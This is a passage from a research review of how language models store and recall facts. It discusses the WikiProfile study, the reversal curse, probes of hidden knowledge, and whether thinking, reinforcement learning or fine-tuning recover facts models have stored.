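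That conclusion is too strong, because a model that stores more facts also has more it can fail to recall. Larger Gemma models stored more facts and directly recalled a larger share of them. The share was 6% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 24% for the 4-billion, 37% for the 12-billion and 47% for the 27-billion.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

A passage about Love and Money contains details that a plain question leaves out, so a model might guess how the passage continues without having stored the fact. If the model then failed the plain questions, WikiProfile would wrongly count the fact as a lost key.

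The researchers tried to filter out such cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked about 34,000 possible answers from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. It then checked whether each passage allowed only one answer, and rejected answers that could be guessed with common sense or might change over time. For example, it was told to reject "Iran" as the completion of a sentence about what the Strait of Hormuz lies between, because the passage gives the strait's name in Persian. About 36% of the candidates survived these checks, and later steps removed most of the rest. The researchers also reviewed 237 facts on which the strongest models had all failed at least one question, and dropped 43 as faulty.

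These filters depend on a language model's judgment of what is hard to guess, and the instructions are fairly lenient. They accept "first modern Olympics" as a fair test after a passage about an old stadium in Athens that ends with "hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the". They also accept "Pulitzer Prize for Fiction" for an American novelist who had already won the National Book Award and had another book among the finalists for a 2003 prize. A well-read person could complete both without having seen either sentence.

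The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so most of the answers aren't easy to guess. But a stronger model knows more related information and should guess better, so correct guesses could account for some of Gemini 3 Pro's 98%.

The results with thinking are a partial check on whether the passages measure more than guessing. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that they hadn't encoded. A gap this large would be surprising if the passages only measured guessing, though part of it could come from some facts being easier to work out than others, both from a passage and by thinking.

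Gemini 3 Pro recovered 15 of its 26 percentage points of unrecalled facts this way, without seeing the passage. These are the study's most convincing cases of facts that were stored but out of reach. For the other 11 points, the only evidence that the model had stored the facts is that it could complete the passage or answer a question about it. Running the same test on events from after the models' training would be a useful control, since any right answer would have to be a guess.

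### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, the fifth whose Wikipedia pages had the most views, with rare facts, the fifth whose pages had the fewest. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The gap was wider in recall than in encoding for all 13 models except the three smallest Gemma models.

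These results suggest that, for strong models and facts on Wikipedia, most of the gap between rare and popular facts arises when the model retrieves a fact rather than when it stores it. If Gemini 3 Pro had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, and recalled the extra facts at the same rate as the others, its direct recall of rare facts would have risen only from about 60% to 63%. Earlier studies had mostly attributed failures on rare facts to limited storage.

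However, the scoring rules also widen the gap in recall. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has no special difficulty accessing facts, and passes each question 95% of the time for popular facts and 80% for rare ones, with or without the passage. If the results for different questions were independent, it would score as follows.

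| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, known if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |
| Made-up model, encoded | 99.8% | 96.0% | 4 points |
| Made-up model, known if encoded | 81.5% | 41.0% | 40 points |

The made-up model shows the same pattern, even though it does equally well with and without the passage. Real answers to questions about the same fact are far from independent, so the effect on Gemini 3 Pro must be much smaller, but the rules probably still cause some of the contrast between 5 and 21 points. The researchers reached the same main conclusions with five other pass marks, but a different pass mark doesn't change the rule of one success against four. Comparing results on the same question with and without the passage would avoid the problem.

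Thinking helped most with rare facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them to 12.5 points.

The direction of a question mattered much more than its wording, which made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons between Wikipedia-like and natural questions.

### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues, who named the reversal curse, showed it most clearly by fine-tuning GPT-3 models on facts about invented celebrities. The training sentences gave either the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of...") or the description first, with 30 facts in each order and 30 wordings of each fact. When a question followed the training order, the largest model gave the exact answer 50% of the time for facts with the name first and 97% for facts with the description first. When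 the question reversed the order, it was right at most 0.1% of the time.

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than the name of another invented celebrity. Larger models, more facts and more wordings didn't help, and neither did adding other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders.

The training method seems to be one cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on every text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computing.

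In WikiProfile, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. But with multiple choice, nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both.

Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign of failed access. A model often picks the right band from a list but can't name it unprompted. If it had stored no connection that leads from Bobby Paterson to Love and Money, it should struggle with the reverse question in any format. In a summary that Google published in August 2026, they call picking the answer from a list "recognition" and naming it unprompted "recall".

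Recognition questions are easier to answer correctly without knowing the fact, though. In the published example, the options for the reverse question are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question mentions Friends Again as the other musicians' former band, so a model can rule that option out without knowing anything about Paterson.

The options may also let the model avoid the reverse direction altogether. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned several chat models on the same kind of invented celebrities, then gave the models a description and asked for the name, either as an open question or with four names to choose from. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Open answers are scored by how much of the right name they contain, and random guessing would score 25% on multiple choice.

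| Order in the training text | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The first row matches WikiProfile, since the model could recognise names it couldn't produce. The second row is stranger, because the model could usually write the name when asked directly but did little better than chance when picking it from four options.

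Models asked to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option nearly always started from a name, which likely explains the results. Given four names, a model can recall what it learned about each person and check which description matches the question. This works if the training text put the name first. If the text put the description first, the model can't recall the description from the name, and trying to do so seems to interfere with the answer it could have given directly.

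So picking the right band doesn't prove that a model has stored a link from Paterson to Love and Money. It may have stored only the link from the band to Paterson, and checked each band on the list for that link. This fits an earlier result by Lu and colleagues, whose models needed about as much capacity to store a fact in both directions as to store two unrelated facts.

Whether the failure is one of storage or access then depends on what counts as a fact. If "Paterson formed Love and Money" is one fact, the model has stored it but can't retrieve it from Paterson's name. If each direction is a separate association, the reverse one may be missing. The multiple-choice results show that the model has enough information to answer, but not that it stores the connection in both directions.

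This choice has a large effect on WikiProfile's main result. GPT-5 failed at least one of the four plain questions for 35% of the facts it had encoded, but failed a direct question for only 17%. So about half of its recall failures without thinking were facts for which it could answer the direct questions. Someone who mainly asks direct questions, such as who played bass in Love and Money, would see far fewer recall failures than the main figures suggest.

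### Knowledge that doesn't reach the output

Researchers can also look for stored facts in the model's internal state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked in *Inside-Out* whether that state contains more knowledge than the model's outputs express. They call the difference hidden knowledge.

They measure knowledge of a fact by whether a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they collect candidate answers, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

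$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

Three of the scores use only the model's output probabilities. These are the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that it writes "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The fourth comes from a probe trained on about 2,000 other questions. The probe reads the model's internal state after a question and a candidate answer and estimates whether the answer is right.

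One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model, Gemma 2 9B, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. There were two right and four wrong candidates, which made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer to rank.

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
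| Probability of "True" | 5 of 8 |
| Probe of the internal state | 8 of 8 |

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model generated 1,000 sampled answers to each question, and the researchers added the right answer if it hadn't appeared. The probe beat the best output-based score for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best output-based score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

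For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Missing answers limit how much the probe can improve accuracy. Greedy decoding gave 21% accuracy on average, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised it to 24%. Adding the right answer to the samples whenever it was missing raised it to 32%.

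The study is strong evidence that models can recognise answers they almost never produce, but weaker evidence that they have stored the facts. The probe trains on questions of the same four kinds, so it could learn what plausible answers look like. In the bus example, the question contains the word "Volvo", so a probe that favoured answers resembling the question would get it right without any knowledge of buses. Testing the probe on facts the model could not have seen in training would show how much this matters.

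Some of the knowledge is also not very hidden. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than the other two output-based scores in every case, and for Llama it closed much of the gap to the probe.

Sok and colleagues found a similar split between recognising an answer and finding it when they supplied the first token of the right answer. In 43% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, the right first token was among those the model considered likely, but the model chose another. In the other 57%, it was not among them, yet supplying it still corrected about two-fifths of those errors. Searching through possible first letters without knowing the answer helped little, because Llama usually ranked its own wrong beginning above the right one.

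Sok and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B reason through each question 16 times. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. They describe this test as the criterion that Calderon and colleagues use for encoded facts, but it is much looser. WikiProfile tests encoding without thinking and requires most gradable answers to be right, whereas one success in 16 attempts can easily be a lucky guess.

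### Which facts are probably missing

WikiProfile covers facts from Wikipedia that developers have probably trained on many times. Even the least viewed fifth of these facts concerns subjects with their own page. The researchers warn that the results may not hold for other kinds of text.

On the hardest questions in Li's test, which cover much more obscure facts, the typical model scored about 8%, and thinking didn't help. In WikiProfile, thinking rarely helped with facts that a model hadn't encoded, so Li's result is consistent with most of these facts being missing. It doesn't prove it, because Li didn't give the models passages to complete.

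The main cause of failure also depends on the model's size. For Gemma 3 4B, encoding failures made up 57% of all the facts, about twice as many as recall failures, so missing facts are the main problem for a small model even on Wikipedia. Both problems are common for Gemma 3 27B. Only the largest models fail on Wikipedia facts mostly because they can't access them.

The line between a missing fact and one that is out of reach may be blurry. Training strengthens an association a little with each mention, so a model could hold a rare fact too weakly to answer a plain question, but strongly enough to complete the sentence after 100 words of context. More repetition might then let the model recall the fact directly, just as it would for a fact the model had never stored.

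This matters for Calderon and colleagues' prediction that future gains may depend less on scaling than on teaching models to use what they already store. Larger Gemma models recalled a larger share of the facts they had encoded, so adding parameters could also help models recall what they store. WikiProfile is good at showing that a model has stored something about a fact, but it can't show whether the most efficient way to improve recall of that fact is a larger model, more training text or better use of the existing weights.

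## Can reasoning or further training recover facts?

If the largest models have already stored most Wikipedia facts, they might recall more of them without getting bigger. Letting a model reason before it answers, or training it further on questions, helps it recall facts that it can already produce occasionally. Both methods do much less for facts it almost never produces, and teaching it those facts with ordinary fine-tuning can make it worse at recalling others.

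### Answers that appear only with thinking

Thinking is clearly useful for questions with several steps, such as who the mother of a film's director was. It is less clear why it should help with one-step questions such as "Where was Dante born?", but in WikiProfile it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded and couldn't recall directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose thinking they could switch on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The questions came from SimpleQA Verified, where 90% need only one step, and from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates to turn Wikidata facts into questions.

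A higher score with thinking could mean that the model found answers it couldn't reach before, or that it gave answers it already had more often. To separate these, the researchers drew 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If *c* of *n* drawn answers are right, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A fact the model gets right in 3 of 100 answers scores 3% at *k* = 1, 27% at *k* = 10 and 88% at *k* = 50. A fact it never gets right scores zero at every *k*.

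The gap between scores with and without thinking lasted up to *k* = 100 samples and often widened. If thinking only made existing answers more frequent, the gap should shrink as *k* grows. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled the score at some values of *k*. Multi-step questions didn't gain more than one-step questions, though the multi-step sample was too small to be sure.

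I think this is good evidence that thinking widens the set of answers a model can give, and weaker evidence that all the extra right answers come from memory. Models often list candidate answers while thinking, which could make their final answers more varied. If a model can recall only the decade a town was founded, 100 varied guesses will usually include the right year.

### Filler text and related facts

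Gekhman and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the cause. They replaced its thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. The table shows how often a single answer was right.

| Before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

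The filler contains no information, so the researchers conclude that the model uses the extra tokens for computation. Each token passes through all the layers, and the answer can draw on the results. Writing the filler sentence only once helped less than repeating it, so the gain doesn't come just from switching to thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, adding more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and hurt beyond that.

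In one case, when answering without thinking, the model gave 2019 as the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the right year, 2018, both after its own thinking, which contained nothing useful, and after long filler. A single switch between neighbouring years could easily be luck, so the averages are better evidence.

When the model answered only once, meaningless filler text gave at least three quarters of the gain from thinking. The researchers consider the content of the thinking more important, because facts from it recovered most of the gain when the model was sampled many times. They had a language model extract these facts, remove any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt. With thinking off, the model did much better with this list than with filler of similar length. When the list replaced the model's thinking,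 performance matched full thinking on EntityQuestions.

With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. When it could think first, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly when researchers gave it the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. The researchers call this factual priming, and it resembles prompts that ask a model to write background before answering.

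The filter probably leaves some clues in the list, because it removes only statements that link the answer to the question. The right name can still appear in another fact, and a list of nine earlier kings rules out nine wrong answers. Thinking helps in these cases, but not always because one memory triggers another.

### When the thinking contains invented facts

The model writes these facts itself, so some are false. Gekhman and colleagues had the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check each fact separately, this time with web search. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

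Much of that gap comes from harder questions, which produce more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared thinking that contained true facts with thinking that contained false ones on the same question. False facts still lowered the share of right answers, but by much less. When the share of right answers with false facts was plotted against the share with true facts, the fitted line had a slope of about 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect.

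A false fact probably does harm the same way a true one helps, by steering the model towards answers that fit it. But the comparison shows only a correlation, because a sample that goes wrong early may produce both a false fact and a wrong answer. Inserting false facts into reasoning that had none would test whether they cause wrong answers.

The researchers also estimated what a model would gain from using only the better thinking.

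| Thinking used | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only if it states facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only if it states facts and all are true | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Gains of about 3 points are modest for this much checking, and someone with a search tool could look up the answer instead. The method is more useful for training, where developers could reward reasoning that contains only true facts.

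### Longer thinking, more wrong answers

Turning thinking on helps most models, but making it longer usually doesn't. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models at several lengths of thinking on SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and a set of multi-step questions. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as much thinking at the highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed. Gemini 2.5 was an exception, gaining over 6 points on SimpleQA when its thinking limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because it often couldn't finish thinking under the lower limit.

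Wrong answers often increased with longer thinking. On SimpleQA, their share rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined with less thinking. In a few models, longer thinking reduced wrong answers, but mostly because they declined more often. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined instead in 93% of cases and answered correctly in the rest.

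The length of thinking mainly changes how readily a model answers, much as Epoch AI's instruction to guess does. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005". After inventing supporting details, it was "fairly sure" of that year, which was wrong.

### Rewarding right answers

Thinking doesn't change a model's weights, but further training does. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a question and a program scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

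Suppose a model gets a fact right in 3 of 100 samples, and training draws eight answers per round. The chance that at least one of the eight is right is 22%. If exactly one is right, it scores 1 against an average of 1/8, so training pushes it up strongly and pushes the seven wrong answers down slightly. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. After ten rounds, the chance that the right answer has come up at least once is 91%, or higher if training reinforces it along the way.

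If a model gets a fact right in none of 100 samples, its chance of getting it right in any one sample might still be 1 in 500. At that rate, 100 samples would all miss the fact 82% of the time, and ten rounds would have a 15% chance of producing it. But the probability could also be far lower. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is Yungay the capital of?", for which a model gave the correct answer, Yungay Province, a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. No realistic number of samples would contain it, so training would have no correct answer to reinforce.

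Ma and Hewitt (2026) used this kind of training to improve gpt-oss-20b's thinking in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They rewarded correct answers to TriviaQA questions, and accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Some of that gain may come from overlap between TriviaQA's training and test questions. On Natural Questions, which the model hadn't trained on, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9%.

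The reasoning didn't look much better after training. When the trained model got a question right that the original had missed, it often just named the right answer sooner. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) also attributes the advantage of reasoning models to better access to stored knowledge. Prompting ordinary chat models to work through related entities closed much of the gap.

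### Training without thinking

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer without thinking first. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the answers. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 → 46.4 | 63.5 → 69.9 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
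| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8 → 36.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.4 → 34.1 | 49.4 → 59.9 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The researchers checked in several ways whether training had simply taught the models new facts. They removed every test question that asked about the same fact as a training question. Models trained on one question set also improved on the others, except SimpleQA. The gap between the original and trained models narrowed considerably when the researchers drew up to 256 answers per question, so the original models could already produce most of the right answers but rarely did.

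On Natural Questions, training also fixed far more of the failed questions whose answers had already appeared in the original model's samples.

| Right answers in 128 samples before training | Failed questions answered correctly afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The models learned most from questions they had never answered correctly in 128 samples. Training on these alone gave 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for an equal number of questions that the models usually got right. A correct answer can still come up during training even if it was missing from the first 128 samples, as in the example of the 1-in-500 fact.

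Part of the gain may come from how the models phrase their answers. In a check of 200 answers, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, never accepted an answer that people had rejected. Its only errors were marking right answers wrong, which it did for 11% of answers before training and 5% afterwards. If the sample is typical, about 6 points of the improvement came from the judge recognising more of the right answers. The average gain outside SimpleQA was about 10 points, so roughly half of it would remain.

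The models may also have learned which answers are common, as trained prompts did for BERT. This seems most likely on PopQA, where the questions follow 16 templates. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen's PopQA score to 22.1%, almost as much as reinforcement learning did. Learning which answers are common doesn't explain the Natural Questions results, where fine-tuning raised scores by at most 2.6 points.

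### Why practice on some facts helps with others

The test questions were about different facts from the training questions, so training can't have reinforced those answers directly and must have changed something more general. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows one way this can happen.

Two copies of a small model were fine-tuned on invented capitals. One copy saw each fact in five forms, such as a statement and a question, and the other saw only statements. Both then learned a new set of capitals, written only as statements. When prompted in a new form, "- Capital of X:", the copy trained on five forms answered 97.7% correctly and the other answered none correctly. Both were almost perfect when the prompt matched the statements.

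Practice helped even when the facts were false. After practice on capitals paired with the wrong countries, accuracy on two new forms of prompt averaged 68%, compared with 1% without practice. Practice on currencies gave 94%. But the skill mostly transferred to prompts that ended like the practice ones. For "X's capital is", accuracy rose only from 4% to 17%.

The model seems to look up the fact using its internal state just before the answer. When Jang and colleagues replaced that state in a failing prompt with the one from a successful prompt, accuracy rose from 0% to 96%. So a model can learn how to respond to a type of question separately from the facts, and reinforcement learning may improve recall partly by teaching it how to respond. The link to reinforcement learning is only plausible, because the experiments didn't involve it and used small models with invented facts.

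### Teaching facts the model lacks

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers, including ones it would never have produced itself. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects facts the model already knows. They sorted facts into four grades, from HighlyKnown to Unknown, and fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on question sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. They then tested the model on other facts.

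The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on the test questions fell as it learned them. With half the training facts Unknown, accuracy was 43.0% when training stopped at its best point and 38.8% after the model had learned all the training facts. Training only on Unknown facts lowered accuracy much more, from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end on HighlyKnown test facts. The effect also appeared on relations that weren't in the training set.

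The researchers think the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) later reported a more direct kind of spillover, in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

Stopping early or removing the Unknown facts avoided most of the harm. Replacing their answers with "I don't know" did too, but it lowered recall. The model then answered 58.7% of questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is only 36% of all questions. Training on facts of the middle grade, which the model gets right with some prompts, worked best, with 43.6% accuracy compared with 40.5% for training on HighlyKnown facts.

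This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' result, because Unknown facts are ones the model never got right in 170 attempts, and reinforcement learning gained most from very similar facts. The results probably differ because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model produces itself, whereas fine-tuning trains it on the answer to every fact, including answers it never produces.

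PretrainRL tries to add rare facts earlier, through continued pretraining. It makes the right answer more likely and the common wrong answers the model tends to give less likely. Qwen3-4B rose from 13.1% to 37.7% on PopQA, but Liu and colleagues trained it on about 13,000 of PopQA's 14,000 questions, so the gain probably shows mostly that the model memorised the answers. Ordinary continued training on the same facts is a more useful comparison, and it reached 30.0%. The extra 8 points give some support to the idea that popular answers crowd out rare ones.

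### Rewards from word counts

Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, built popularity into the training reward. Their method, CorVer, scores each sentence of the model's thinking as well as the final answer. A small program picks out the subject and object of each sentence and counts how often their words appear close together in Wikipedia. The sentence's reward falls by 0.2 if the count is zero and rises by 0.1 if it is 20 or more.

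The count is a rough measure of truth. In a check of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. The false sentence "Dante was born in Rome" would probably earn a reward because Wikipedia often mentions both, while a true sentence about an obscure person could lose points.

The training still worked on all six models tested, raising accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on PopQA and 2.3 points on SimpleQA. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B, in percent.

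| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 36.7 | 18.5 | 2.2 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 59.6 | 39.8 | 20.1 | 2.7 |
| Reward for each sentence as well | 66.2 | 45.5 | 26.3 | 3.9 |

The comparison may make the sentence rewards look better than they are, because the answer reward was weak. It relied on text matching, and Yang and colleagues also lost most of their gain when they used exact match instead of a judge.

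On PopQA, scores rose 12.3 points on the quarter of questions about the most popular subjects and 7.0 points on the quarter about the least popular. The gain on rare subjects is encouraging because the method penalises rare facts. Fan and colleagues suggest that the penalty stops the model from inventing links between obscure entities.

### Facts with nothing to recover

The limits of all these methods are clearest on SimpleQA. The three small models still scored about 4% after direct reinforcement learning, and Ma and Hewitt's training raised gpt-oss-20b's score only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. On Li's obscure facts, thinking added 2.3 points on average.

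Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this limit for thinking. If a question has *m* equally likely answers, and the model's weights contain an amount of information *I* about the right one, then

$$\Pr[\text{wrong}] \ge 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday that the model has never seen, *I* is zero and *m* is 365, so the model is wrong at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. This bound is loose, since a random guess is wrong 99.7% of the time. The proof assumes that no other fact gives a clue to the answer, so the model can still work out a fact by reasoning if it follows from others. The bound also holds after training on other people's birthdays, because they contain no information about this one.

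The proof doesn't show that the failed SimpleQA questions are of this kind. Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to correct answers being too rare to reinforce, which could happen whether the model lacked a fact or had stored it but could rarely recall it. Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, which have probably stored few of SimpleQA's facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking gets 28% of SimpleQA Verified right, so the same training would have far more correct answers to reinforce.
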